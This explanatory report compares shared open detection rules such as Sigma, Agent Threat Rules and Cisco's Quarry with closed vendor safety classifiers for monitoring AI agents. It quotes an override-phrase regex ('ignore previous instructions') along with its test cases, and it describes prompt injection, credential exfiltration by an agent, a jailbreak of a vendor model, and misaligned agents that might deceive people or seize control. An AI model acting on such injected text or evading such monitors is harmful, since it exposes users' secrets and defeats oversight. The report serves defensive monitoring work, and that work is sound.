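# Shared open detection rules and proprietary safety classifiers for monitoring AI agents

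## How detection rules and safety classifiers work

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as running commands, reading files or sending requests. *When the Sensor Starts Thinking*, a Stack Overflow article on network defence, distinguishes agents from older automation. An agent keeps track of a task over many steps and chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones, whereas a conventional model scores one input and stops. The software around an agent can keep a session log, which records its messages, tool calls and tool results in order during one task. Suppose an agent opens a web page on which a stranger has planted instructions, and then sends a file of passwords to an unfamiliar address. The planted text is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that tries to make it follow someone else's instructions. The log will contain the planted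 text, followed by the outgoing request. Monitoring an agent means finding such sequences among a very large number of harmless ones.

A detection rule is a written, machine-readable description of something suspicious that triggers an alert when data match it. A safety classifier is a trained model that scores text or actions for harm or attack and flags anything that scores above a threshold. Rules are easy to share because anyone who can read one can also check, copy or edit it. Many vendors, however, sell closed classifiers, which means they do not publish the model's trained parameters (weights), training data or exact criteria.

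The choice between shared rules and proprietary classifiers is new for AI agents. Computer security has decades of experience with shared rules, and people who build monitors for agents have begun to borrow from it. SigmaHQ, the project behind Sigma, one of the rule systems described below, lists Agent Threat Rules among its related projects. Agent Threat Rules is an open format for describing attacks on AI agents, and it has a tool that exports its rules to Sigma. The older systems are therefore good examples of how a rule works.

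### Alerting and blocking

A detector that finds something can report it or stop it. Snort, a system that inspects network traffic, has actions for both. According to Cisco's guide to Snort 3 rules, "alert" only records an event, "drop" discards the offending packet (a small unit of network data), and "block" discards the packet and the rest of the session.

Whether a detection rule can block an action depends on where the detector sits as well as on what the rule says. According to Cisco's *Intrusion Rule Header Action*, a drop rule acts as an alert rule in a passive deployment, where the sensor watches traffic that does not have to pass through it. Likewise, software that reads an agent's session log after the task has ended can only alert. To block a command, it has to sit between the agent and its tools and return a verdict before the command runs. False blocks do more harm than false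 alerts, because they break a task that was going well rather than waste an analyst's time.

Snort also has a "pass" action for exceptions. An administrator may want an alert whenever someone logs in anonymously to a file server, except on one server where anonymous logins are allowed. A pass rule for that server turns off the alert there and leaves it on everywhere else.

### Snort, ClamAV and YARA

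Cisco Talos' *Snort* page describes Snort as an open-source intrusion prevention system that analyses traffic in real time. Snort dates from 1998, according to Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML White Paper* (2024). Talos, Cisco's threat research group, writes the official ruleset, which comes in paid and free tiers. Stultz (2024), in *Talos launching new machine learning-based exploit detection engine*, says that analysts take a new vulnerability apart, isolate the input an attacker must send to trigger it, and write a rule to detect that input.

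A Snort rule has a header and a body. In one example from Cisco's guide, the header sets the action to "alert" and the protocol to HTTP, the protocol of the web. The body limits the rule to traffic travelling towards the server on an established connection, and specifies that the address portion of the request must contain the word "malicious". The rule also includes a message for the analyst and an identifying number. The engine is the software that reads rules and checks data against them. It decodes the protocol before matching starts, so a rule's author can name a part of a web request without having to work out where that part begins in the stream of bytes.

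ClamAV is an open-source virus scanner whose rules are called signatures. ClamAV's *Extended signature format* describes the basic kind as a single line of text containing a name for the malware, a number for the file type, a position in the file, and a pattern of bytes. The position can be anywhere in the file, a fixed distance from its start or end, or, in programs, a distance from the point where execution begins.

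Other ClamAV signatures are hashes, which are much narrower. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing a single byte of the file changes the fingerprint, so a hash signature recognises only exact copies, while one content signature can match a large cluster of related files. Between October 2017 and December 2020, the number of content signatures in ClamAV's daily database grew more than fiftyfold, from about 4,000 to more than 220,000, while the number of hashes grew from over 1.6 million to more than 4 million (ClamAV, 2021).

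ClamAV's maintainers pack signatures into databases, digitally sign them so that tampering can be detected, and publish updates once or twice a day. A companion program, FreshClam, checks for a newer version, downloads only the changed lines where it can, verifies the digital signature, and by default test-loads the result before replacing the old copy. According to the ClamAV FAQ, anyone who needs a detection sooner can save a signature in a text file beside the official databases, and the scanner will load it too. Maintainers also retire signatures. After a round of retirements in December 2025, ClamAV (2025) listed the main database at 85 MiB and the daily one at 22 MiB, down from 117 and 105 MB in 2021.

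YARA also works on files, as well as the memory of running programs, but it lets rule authors write more complex logic. According to the YARA documentation, a rule contains strings, which are pieces of text or bytes to look for, and a condition, which is a true-or-false expression. The file matches if the condition is true. Strings can contain wildcards and gaps of variable length. A condition might require either of two strings together with either of two others, or one string exactly six times and another more than ten times, or a file above a certain size. Engineers at VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, run its newer YARA engine, *yara-x 1.19.0*, over billions of files with tens of thousands of rules.

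### Sigma, and one rule field by field

Sigma applies the same idea to log events, the records that computers keep of logins, program launches and similar activity. Session logs are the closest equivalent for AI agents. Sigma rules use YAML, a plain-text format of named fields and values. SigmaHQ's repository holds more than 3,000 rules, which range from general descriptions of attacker behaviour to rules for one current campaign.

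*Sigma rules! The generic signature format for SIEM systems* (Verhoef, 2020) goes through a short rule called "Remove Immutable File Attribute". (A SIEM is a product that gathers an organisation's logs in one place and searches them.) Linux lets an administrator mark a file as immutable, so that nobody can alter or delete it until someone removes the mark. The command `chattr -i` removes the mark, and an intruder may need to run it before tampering with a protected file.

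The rule opens with fields meant for people and catalogues, including a title, a long identifier that stays the same when the rule is copied, and a one-line description. It lists Jakob Weinzettl as the author, September 2019 as the date and "experimental" as the status. Two tags place the behaviour under defence evasion in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. A reference links to a published simulation of the technique, which a defender can run to check whether the rule fires.

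Next comes the log source: the product is Linux and the service is auditd, the Linux auditing service. On a machine that does not keep those records the rule will never fire, however good it is. Then comes the part that does the detecting:

```
detection:
    selection:
        type: 'EXECVE'
        a0|contains: 'chattr'
        a1|contains: '-i'
    condition: selection
```

"Selection" is the rule author's name for a group of tests. The first test requires a record of type EXECVE, which auditd writes when a program starts. `a0` is the program's name and `a1` is its first argument, and "contains" matches the given text anywhere in the field. Sigma joins tests on separate fields with "and", so all of them must match. If a field had a list of values, matching any one would be enough. The condition specifies which groups must match, and this rule has only one group.

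The remaining two fields are the level and the false positives. The level, "medium", suggests how urgently an analyst should look. The false positives field lists an administrator handling immutable files, for instance for backups. This entry matters because the administrator and the intruder type the same command and leave the same record, so the detection block cannot tell them apart.

Only that block determines whether an event matches. Wazuh's *Rules*, the documentation of a monitoring product that uses an extended form of Sigma, states that the descriptive metadata has no effect on whether a rule fires. The metadata is there to help the person reading the alert understand it.

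Sigma leaves the searching to other products. A converter translates the rule into the query language of whichever product holds the logs, and for Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, Verhoef's converter produced this:

```
(type:"EXECVE" AND a0.keyword:*chattr* AND a1.keyword:*\-i*)
```

Translation removes the title, the author and the warning about backups, leaving only the three tests. It is less straightforward for more complex rules, which can exclude known harmless cases with "and not" or add up values over time. Another of Verhoef's examples fires when DNS queries (requests to look up internet names) from one address total more than 300,000 characters within a minute, a pattern that no single query would reveal.

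### How a classifier learns to score

People who write detection rules decide by hand how general each rule should be. According to Cisco's white paper, a narrow signature misses even modest variations on a known attack, while a broad one flags legitimate traffic, and security teams often deploy only narrow signatures because they worry about false alarms. With a classifier, training on examples determines how general the detection is.

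The Snort rule-writing guide shows how a classifier is trained by building a toy model from scratch for SnortML, the machine-learning engine that Cisco added to Snort in March 2024. The training data consists of two fragments of web requests. One is harmless and is labelled 0. The other is labelled 1 and contains an SQL injection, an attempt to smuggle database commands into a field meant for ordinary input. A small neural network with 11,345 weights processes the bytes in order and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training runs through the examples 100 times, adjusting the weights to move the output towards the labels, and by the end the network classifies both correctly. When the guide tests the network on a variant of the attack that was not in the training data, it outputs 0.97 and Snort raises an alert.

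This exercise illustrates the mechanism reasonably well, but it is very weak evidence that the network can recognize attacks. The harmless example is five characters long and the attack is several times longer, so a network that had learned only to flag long inputs would have done just as well. Stultz, who walks through the same exercise, notes that a production model would use far more data.

A classifier triggers an alert when its score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. The score can also help route alerts. Stack Overflow's article suggests that an alert backed by both a matching signature and a score of 0.97 should take a different route from one based only on a model score of 0.61.

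A safety classifier for AI agents goes through the same stages, but its examples are prompts, replies and tool calls, and the labels follow a written policy that defines what counts as harmful. With a closed classifier, the customer typically sends text to the vendor's server and receives a score or a category.

An analyst learns less from a classifier's alert than from a rule's. With a Sigma rule, the analyst can open the rule and see which test matched. According to Stack Overflow, a SnortML alert includes the score and the text that triggered it, but doesn't show which bytes raised the score.

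### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Any detector, written or trained, can be right in two ways and wrong in two. It can flag a real attack (a true positive) or miss one (a false negative), and it can flag a harmless case (a false positive) or leave it alone (a true negative). Three ratios follow from these counts:

- Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
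- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags: false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives).
- Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).

In Cisco's published tests, SnortML detected 539 of 540 attack queries (99.8% recall) from BreakingPoint, a commercial traffic generator. Snort already had hand-written signatures for all of these attacks, so the result does not measure how well the model handles unknown attacks, which is what Cisco built it for.

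The developers also ran SnortML over 9,836,863 queries from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It raised 463 alerts, of which 220 were real attacks and 243 were false alarms. The false positive rate was about 0.0025%, or one in 40,000 harmless queries, but precision, the share of alerts that were real attacks, was only 47.5%. Attacks were so rare in this traffic that even this low false positive rate produced more false alarms than real detections. With ten times as many attacks in the same traffic and the same error rates, precision would have been about 90%.

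Cisco's headline figure for that test is 99.99% accuracy, meaning the share of all verdicts that were right. That figure is nearly worthless here, because a detector that never raised an alert would have been wrong only on the 220 attacks and would have scored slightly higher. Cisco also reports no missed attacks among the nearly ten million queries, but doesn't explain how it checked for them.

The false positive rate also depends on the traffic. It was 0.37% on queries from the thousand most visited websites, roughly 150 times the Common Crawl figure. A rate measured on one organisation's data may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on another's.

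### What can be open and what can be closed

A detection system has several parts, and its makers can publish some and keep others private, although people often call the whole system "open" or "closed". The rule format is the agreed syntax for writing rules, the rule text is the rules themselves, and the engine is the program that applies them. Test data are the attacks and harmless cases used to test the detector. A classifier has model weights instead of rule text. Either kind of system may come with a written policy that explains in ordinary language what it is supposed to catch.

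These parts can be replaced or published separately. In *YARA-X is stable!*, Alvarez (2025) announced a new YARA engine with familiar rule syntax and put the original into maintenance, with bug fixes but no new features. Sigma's rules are open to everyone, but many run inside commercial log products whose code is private. A vendor can likewise publish its full policy and keep the weights secret, or release the weights and disclose little about the training data.

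| System | Rule format | Engine | Rule text | Test data | Model weights | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snort | Open | Open source | Readable, partly by subscription | Talos keeps its own | None in rules; SnortML loads separate model files | A message in each rule, often with references |
| ClamAV | Open | Open source | Readable | Maintainers keep their own | None | Little beyond the malware's name |
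| YARA | Open | Open source | Each author decides | Each author decides | None | Optional notes in the rule |
| Sigma | Open | Open converter; the log product's engine is often closed | Open, under the Detection Rule License | Some rules link to public attack simulations | None | Description, severity and known false positives |
| Typical closed classifier | No rule format; the vendor's own interface | Closed | None; the weights take its place | Closed | Closed | Often a public summary, with the exact criteria private |

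SnortML does not fit into a single row of the table because it puts a learned model inside a rule system. Its classifier runs in parallel with ordinary signature matching, and either can raise an alert. Stultz's announcement opened the code of the engine and its supporting library but included no promise to open the models Cisco trains. Users can train their own models, since the engine will load any model that is built with the free TensorFlow toolkit and meets a few technical conditions. Cisco's models first covered SQL injection and now also cover two other classes of web attack. They run entirely on the customer's firewall, without sending traffic to the cloud. Cisco distributes new versions through the same channel as new rules.

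An administrator who finds that a Snort rule flags legitimate traffic can read the rule and write an exception. If SnortML raises a false alarm, however, Cisco advises switching the model to alerting only and sending Cisco a report.

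## The case for shared open rules

Advocates of shared rules want everyone who runs an AI agent to be able to read the rule behind an alert and change it if it is wrong, as a Snort administrator can. They argue that attackers use the same attacks on many organisations, and that once somebody has written a rule for an attack, everyone else can reuse it with almost no effort. They also argue that people who can read a rule find its mistakes, and that a rule in a common format does not tie its users to one vendor.

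Advocates rely on different premises. Sigma's creators, Florian Roth and Thomas Patzke, designed it around the last premise. Adam Lin, who started Agent Threat Rules (ATR) in Taiwan in early 2026, relies mostly on the first two. The Project Quarry team at Cisco, which released a rule language for agents in October 2026, wants specialists to develop and check rules together.

Lin also criticized closed vendors in a May 2026 funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects: "The closed vendors have raised hundreds of millions but keep their rules proprietary." Lin believes that safety improvements can reach everyone only through an open standard governed by its community, as YARA is for malware. YARA is a slightly odd example, since a company, VirusTotal, develops its engine. Closed detectors such as Cisco's SnortML models can also reach many people, so an open standard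 isn't the only way to do that. But a vendor has no reason to send its detectors to people who aren't customers, and Lin's goal of reaching everyone includes them.

### Whether the same attacks recur

ATR's stated aim, on its home page, is that "a rule written in Taipei catches an attack first reported in Seattle". This is most plausible for flaws in shared software, because many companies build agents from the same few components and a flaw in one can affect companies anywhere. Socket's *agent-threat-rules*, a page in a catalogue of software packages, includes the README (introductory document) for ATR's code, which matches individual rules to publicly numbered vulnerabilities in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and in two toolkits for building AI applications, Spring AI and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel. An attacker with a working exploit for one of these can try it on every organisation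 that hasn't updated the software.

Agent skills are another good case for shared rules. A skill is a set of instructions, usually in a file named SKILL.md, that an agent loads to learn a task. People download skills from public registries, so a malicious one reaches all its victims as the same file. In ATR's April 2026 open call, *Sovereign AI Defense*, Lin reported scanning 96,096 skills from six registries and finding 751 malicious ones and three coordinated campaigns. When one group makes many malicious skills, a single rule may catch many of them.

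The premise is weaker for prompt injections in ordinary language, because an attacker can write one for a single target. A shared rule can catch attacks that differ from each other only if they have a common feature that the rule's author can describe. ATR's README acknowledges that its patterns miss paraphrased attacks.

Harmless behaviour also varies between organisations. For instance, only an organisation's own staff know how often its administrators run `chattr -i`, the command that Verhoef's Sigma rule flags. Companies can share knowledge about an attack through a common rule, but each company still has to supply its own exceptions.

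### What it costs to reuse a rule

According to an April 2026 comparison on ATR's website, a company that writes its own rules starts from nothing and needs a full-time security engineer to maintain them, whereas ATR's ruleset is free to use. Copying a rule is indeed free, but one group of researchers found that using a large number of copied rules takes some work.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes a system for finding malicious intent in agent skills. For a fast first pass that scans a skill without running it, the researchers collected 115,209 existing rules from Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor, a set of text patterns, and from YARA collections on a public list. These were general-purpose rules that had not been designed for agent skills. Removing duplicates and unusable rules left 58,674, about half. The researchers also reviewed the rules' severity, because a pattern that matters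 a great deal in one setting may matter little in another. They still ended up with far more rules than a research group could have written, with little work beyond the sorting.

Outsiders can also use open rules, unlike private ones, for purposes that the rules' authors never planned. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) describes a language model for people who write detection rules. Its developers took 3,635 rules from SigmaHQ's repository, checked that each had the required fields, and turned them into 7,663 training examples. In some examples, the model has to reproduce the original Sigma rule from a plain description of a threat and a few hints about the logs. In others, it has to explain a rule or work out what might trigger it by mistake.

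ATR's README gives an example of how quickly one person's work can become available to everyone. On 7 May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two vulnerabilities in Semantic Kernel. On the morning of 11 May, Microsoft's Copilot coding agent proposed a change to the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, which already used ATR's rules. The change included test inputs that ATR was supposed to detect as attacks on the two vulnerabilities. A little over two hours later, ATR published two new rules.

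That is fast for a project with one maintainer, but the time given in the README starts when Copilot opened its request, four days after the vulnerabilities became public. The new rules also matched only two of Copilot's four test inputs.

### Whether readers find errors

Those two misses are evidence for the third premise. An AI agent from outside the project wrote tests that showed where the rules fell short, and the result is public. According to the README, the agent's request was not an endorsement by Microsoft's security team.

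ATR has several channels for corrections of this kind. Anyone can report a missed attack or a false alarm, or propose a rule by filling in a form with the type of attack and one example. A bot turns the form into a draft, but someone still has to write the detection pattern. Customers of a closed classifier can report false alarms too, but they can't point to the part that went wrong or fix it themselves while they wait for the vendor.

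Even so, this premise has the least support. Publishing a rule helps readers find errors only if someone reads it, and reading several hundred text patterns is dull work. Socket's catalogue showed one maintainer and 633 weekly downloads for ATR's main package. The download count excludes companies that get the rules through Microsoft's or Cisco's tools, but those companies are also less likely to read the rules.

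### Independence from a vendor

A program can check whether a Sigma rule is portable. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) evaluates AutoSigma, a system that writes Sigma rules from reports about attackers. A rule counts as valid only if its syntax is correct and the standard Sigma converter can turn it into a query for log products such as Splunk or ELK. A company that switches between these products can keep its rules. A customer who leaves a closed classifier keeps the old alerts and perhaps some settings, but has to start again with the new vendor's categories and thresholds.

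Some vendor employees also want this independence. Cam-Winget (2026), in *Building a Security Framework for the Agentic Enterprise*, calls for more concrete, vendor-neutral security architectures for agents. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, argues that defenders need "operational sovereignty" over AI guardrails, meaning the ability to customise them. Both write for Cisco, which sells AI Defense, a commercial product for protecting AI systems. Their support therefore counts for more than a competitor's would, although a company that sells products around the rules has less reason to care who owns them.

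### How an ATR rule works

ATR's GitHub description presents it as a version of Sigma for attacks on AI agents. Lin made a new format because the existing ones were built for other data. According to the README, Sigma has no built-in way to describe a language model's inputs and outputs or the arguments of a tool call. YARA was not designed for events in a running agent. Public catalogues of risks to agents, such as the top-ten list from the software security foundation OWASP, name the dangers but aren't in a form that a computer can run.

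An ATR rule is a YAML document, like a Sigma rule. It names the input field it inspects, which might be a model's input, the arguments of a tool call, the text of a skill or an agent's configuration. The README's example detects attempts to override the system prompt, which is the standing set of instructions an operator gives a model. This is the part that does the detecting:

```
detection:
  condition: any
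  conditions:
    - field: content
      operator: regex
      value: '(?i)ignore (?:all )?previous instructions'
```

The rule checks the `content` field, which holds the text of the event. A regex, or regular expression, is a pattern that describes a set of strings. In this one, `(?i)` makes the match ignore capitalization and `(?:all )?` makes the word "all" optional, so the rule fires on any text that contains "ignore previous instructions" or "ignore all previous instructions". "Any" means that one matching condition is enough, and this rule has only one.

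A setting elsewhere in the rule restricts it to exchanges over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An engine that follows the specification must not apply this rule to skill files, or a skill rule to MCP traffic.

Unlike Sigma, ATR requires every rule to include its own test cases. In the example, the rule must fire on a sentence telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and reveal the system prompt, but not on a request to ignore a typo in a previous message. Both sentences contain "ignore" and "previous", so the harmless one shows readers what the author meant the rule to exclude. An experimental rule needs at least one test of each kind and a stable rule at least five. Anyone can run the tests with a single command.

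The tests catch a rule that doesn't do what its author intended, or that stops working after an edit. They are a poor measure of how many real attacks the ruleset catches, because the same person often writes the pattern and the tests. Lin acknowledged this in Help Net Security's June 2026 article *Agent Threat Rules*. Every rule had passed its own tests, even where the ruleset detected nothing in a public collection of attacks.

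The reference engine is written in TypeScript and can be used from Python through a wrapper called pyATR. Every match must include the rule's identifier and severity, and the engine skips draft and retired rules unless the user asks for them. ATR's command-line tool can also export the rules as Splunk or Elasticsearch queries, or as a plain list of patterns for any product that supports regular expressions. Any engine may implement the format, but a second one was still only planned in May 2026, so for now the exports give users more independence than the specification does.

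Vendors can use the open format for rules they keep private. Community rules have identifiers that begin with "ATR", and a vendor can use its own prefix for private ones.

In late May 2026, the README sorted the rules into ten categories:

| Category | Rules | What the rules look for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 172 | Text meant to override the agent's instructions |
| Agent manipulation | 105 | Role-play and other ploys to make it drop its restrictions |
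| Skill compromise | 41 | Malicious or counterfeit skills |
| Context exfiltration | 41 | Theft of keys, system prompts or other users' data |
| Tool poisoning | 27 | Hostile content in a tool's description or reply |
| Privilege escalation | 12 | Attempts to gain access the agent should not have |
| Model abuse | 10 | Use of the model to write malware |
| Excessive autonomy | 8 | Runaway loops and unauthorised payments |
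| Model security | 3 | Attempts to copy a model's behaviour or corrupt its training |
| Data poisoning | 2 | Tampering with an agent's memory or knowledge base |

The first two categories make up about two-thirds of the total, so most ATR rules detect hostile text that somebody aims at an agent. An agent that acts badly of its own accord doesn't need to send itself a prompt injection, and only eight rules dealt with excessive autonomy. This weakens Lin's claim in the Manifund appeal that misaligned agents trying to deceive people or take control would use exactly the attack patterns that ATR is designed to catch. Some of the rules, such as those for stolen credentials, might well help catch such agents.

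### ATR's growth and adoption

In *Sovereign AI Defense*, Lin says ATR began with a scan of 96,096 skills on the first day, followed by 113 rules based on the results by the seventh day and proposals to Cisco, Microsoft and others by the fourteenth. But the README dates its scan of 96,096 skills to 14 April 2026, eleven days after Cisco had accepted the first rules. The file name marks that scan as a second version, so there may have been an earlier one, but Lin's order of events looks doubtful.

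The number of rules then grew so fast that any count needs a date. Snyk's *agent-threat-rules* page, in another package catalogue, gives one of the counts for June.

| Date in 2026 | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | 100 | ATR's website |
| Week of 10 May | 344 | Lin's Manifund appeal |
| Late May | 421, 444 or 450 | ATR's README and package description, on Socket |
| 12 June | 464 | Snyk |
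| 20 June | 652 | ATR's home page |

The three figures for late May come from the same page. The table of categories adds up to 421, a note on standardisation gives 444, and the package description gives 450. The maintainer probably updated some parts and forgot others.

The number of rules nearly doubled in the six weeks to 20 June, while one person maintained the project. In the other funding pitch, Lin describes the work as "AI-tool-augmented" and budgets for language models. ATR's website also advertised a process that responds to a new attack in under an hour. If software drafts many of the rules, the count mainly reflects how easy drafting has become and is a poor guide to how much protection the rules give.

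Cisco was the first large company to adopt ATR. On 3 April it accepted 34 rules into Skill Scanner, its open-source tool for detecting malicious skills. According to ATR's website, this took three days, and Cisco then built an option for loading packs of rules. On 22 April Cisco accepted the full ruleset, which Lin later put at 330 rules. Microsoft accepted 15 rules into its Agent Governance Toolkit on 13 April and 287 on 26 April, with a weekly automatic update.

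Two more organisations followed in May. MISP, a platform security teams use to exchange information about threats, merged ATR material on 10 May. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, is responsible for the platform. On 11 May, Gen Digital, the parent company of Norton, Avast and AVG, merged a set of rules into its tool Sage. The AI governance framework of FINOS, the financial industry's open-source foundation, also cites three ATR rules. FINOS's entry, *Agent Threat Rules (ATR)*, lists the licence as Apache 2.0, but the project itself uses the MIT licence. Both allow free commercial use.

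This is an impressive list for a project only a couple of months old, and outsiders can check it because the merges are public. But the four organisations did quite different things. MISP merged a catalogue of threats and a set of labels, which let its users tag an incident with the number of an ATR rule. The tags help people talk about the same attack, but they don't detect attacks.

The merges cited in ATR's README went into Skill Scanner, which Cisco lists among the AI Defense team's free tools. ATR's package description, however, says the rules have "shipped in Cisco AI Defense", which is also the name of the commercial product. The merges don't show how many people run the rules or what the rules have caught.

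New adopters add themselves to ATR's list by proposing an edit, and the maintainers do not approve entries in advance. The README does separate merges from proposals that other projects were still reviewing. In May, there were eight such proposals, including ones to NVIDIA, IBM and Meta.

Cisco can delete the rules whenever it likes, although ATR's website called each merge "irreversible adoption". Irreversible adoption would count against an open standard, because the fourth premise is that users can leave.

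The website also described ATR as a community-governed standard that no company owns. The claim about ownership is fair, but according to the README from late May, Lin still governed the project alone. There were plans for a nine-seat steering committee and a submission to OASIS, a standards body, but nobody had yet formed the committee. For now, the licence protects users by letting them copy everything and carry on without Lin if Lin stops work or takes the project in a direction they dislike.

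### Project Quarry

Most of what ATR's README describes is searching for text that indicates an attack. Some attacks leave no such text. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) describes Project Quarry as a rule language for attacks that emerge only across a sequence of individually harmless actions.

Cisco announced Quarry on its AI blog in late October 2026 and published the code under the Apache 2.0 licence. Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA* places it in the line that began with Snort and continued with YARA and Sigma. A single agent action, like a single network packet, rarely proves an intrusion, so Quarry examines the whole session log in order, including any MCP exchanges.

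Quarry compiles each rule into a finite-state machine when it loads the rule. A finite-state machine is a simple program that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each new event either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and one of the states triggers an alert. The machine doesn't have to reread the log at every step, because its current state holds all the information the rule needs from earlier events. If compiling reveals an error in a rule's syntax or logic, Quarry stops before it reads any session.

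Goodtech calls Quarry's machines symbolic, which means that each move depends on the result of a test. The test can be exact, such as whether a command contains a certain string, or it can be a classifier's output on whether a passage looks like a prompt injection. One rule can use both kinds. For example, a vision model might check an image for hidden instructions while exact tests track the order of the tool calls.

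This makes Quarry less of an alternative to classifiers than the comparison with Snort suggests. Goodtech contrasts Quarry with systems that rely on a single opaque score. A Quarry rule does show where a score is used and what else has to happen before an alert, but the score itself is no easier to explain than one from SnortML.

When a rule fires, Quarry returns the operations and text that triggered it, so that a person can check the result. Quarry does not block anything by itself, as Antipov (2026) explains in *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру*. Other components can use its findings to issue a warning, stop an action or quarantine it. Quarry works on both stored logs and running agents.

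The release includes a command-line scanner, a Python toolkit, sample rules and a plugin for AI coding assistants. Cisco already uses Quarry in AI Defense and plans to connect it to DefenseClaw, an open-source tool that checks skills, MCP servers and plugins before an agent runs them. Antipov says the team intends Quarry to become an open standard, with specialists writing and checking rules together for many kinds of agent. In the week of its release, it was impossible to tell whether people outside Cisco would take part, and there was little evidence of how well Quarry works. Cisco had not run it on the logs of the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It had only used the published timeline to work out where Quarry might have raised an alert.

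### A worked example

One of Cisco's published examples is a rule for detecting stolen credentials. It raises an alert if an agent sends a request to an outside server within four steps of reading a file that contains passwords.

To apply this rule, the machine has to store whether the agent has read credentials and, if so, how many steps ago. In this invented example, someone asks an agent to tidy up a small website project, and the agent takes the five steps below. The count starts with the step after the agent reads the credentials.

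| Step | What the agent does | What the rule's tests find | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files in the project folder | No credentials read | Waiting |
| 2 | Opens a file that contains the hosting password | Credentials read | Credentials read, 0 steps ago |
| 3 | Runs the project's tests | No outside request | Credentials read, 1 step ago |
| 4 | Writes a summary to a local file | No outside request | Credentials read, 2 steps ago |
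| 5 | Sends a request to an outside server | Outside request, 3 steps after the reading | Alert |

A monitor that judged each step separately would have let all five through, since the agent had permission for each one. The order of the steps matters too. If the agent had contacted the server at step 2 and opened the password file at step 5, the machine would have ended in the state "credentials read, 0 steps ago", with no alert. The agent would not yet have known the password when it sent the request.

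Quarry would return steps 2 and 5 as its evidence, and the analyst would need to check them because the rule has an obvious source of false alarms. Agents usually read a hosting password to log in to the hosting company. An agent that publishes the finished website will read the password and then contact an outside server, so the machine will pass through the same states. An analyst with both steps on screen can tell theft from routine work in a few seconds by checking which server the agent contacted at step 5.

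The rule's author could also narrow it by exempting the hosting company's address, as a Snort pass rule would, or by adding a classifier so that the rule fires only if the agent has already read something that looked like a prompt injection. Adding the classifier would probably remove many false alarms, but the rule would then miss any theft in which the classifier failed to recognise the injection.

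Cisco lets users write their own rules and test them before using them. Users can also have an AI model write the rules. Quarry's developers recommend that a person check AI-written rules before anyone turns on blocking.

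## The case for closed vendor classifiers

ATR's patterns miss reworded attacks, as its README acknowledges. Vendor classifiers may do better, because a model trained on many examples of an attack can recognise another that means the same thing in different words. Google makes this claim for two detectors in the service that monitors agents on its cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*, they apply natural language processing to the Python and Bash scripts that an agent runs. Google says they can identify new malicious code as well as known code because they don't rely on signatures.

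A trained classifier doesn't have to be closed, since anyone can download and run an open-weight one. There are other arguments for keeping a classifier private. A vendor sees traffic from many customers and can learn from attacks that no outsider knows about. An attacker who can't get a copy of the classifier has to look for ways past it on the vendor's servers, which takes more effort. One company is responsible when the product fails, and sales pay for the people who keep it up to date.

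### Reasons to keep a classifier private

The vendors' own documents support the claim about learning from private traffic less than one might expect. Anthropic trains its best-documented classifiers mostly on artificial examples. Google's service analyses an agent's activity in memory and stores nothing unless it finds an incident. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system the company is introducing for businesses, in which the customer's records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls and the customer's own staff do any human review by default. Businesses want this privacy, but vendors can learn little from their traffic without keeping it.

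Private traffic is more clearly useful for measuring false alarms. Before a vendor lets a new classifier block anything, it can run the classifier silently on weeks of real conversations and count what it would have refused. Lin has no comparable way to measure how often an ATR rule raises false alarms at other companies.

Someone with a copy of a classifier can test as many attacks on it as they like, for free and without being noticed. With a closed classifier, every attempt goes through an account, and the vendor can charge for it. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output, to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to the categories in which Anthropic's false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026, but innocent customers whose requests are wrongly blocked in those categories are charged too.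 None of this shows how much secrecy slows attackers down in practice.

The best example of accountability with a closed classifier is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 as its most capable public model. The discovery of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, led to US export controls. By 1 July the model was back with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, though this figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles other techniques. The government had only one company to deal with, and once that company had retrained the classifier, every user of the model had the new version, whereas nobody can withdraw an open ruleset from the companies that have copied it.

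Having one responsible party also means everyone depends on that party to notice and admit its own lapses. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Customers could not have discovered this themselves.

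Vendors can also put more money and people into their classifiers. The paper on Anthropic's current classifier design has 29 authors, and the company arranged more than 1,700 hours of attacks to test the result, while ATR has only Lin. A company that sells access to a model also loses business when its filter annoys users, so it has a commercial reason to fix false alarms as well as missed attacks.

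### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

Anthropic calls these systems constitutional classifiers. Their original purpose was to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic now runs similar classifiers for cybersecurity. It announced the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the design that replaced it, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company revised one of its classifiers in August.

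The process begins with a document. The "constitution" of a classifier is a collection of rules, in ordinary language, about what it should allow and what it should catch. One of Anthropic's examples is that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published four categories with long lists of examples:
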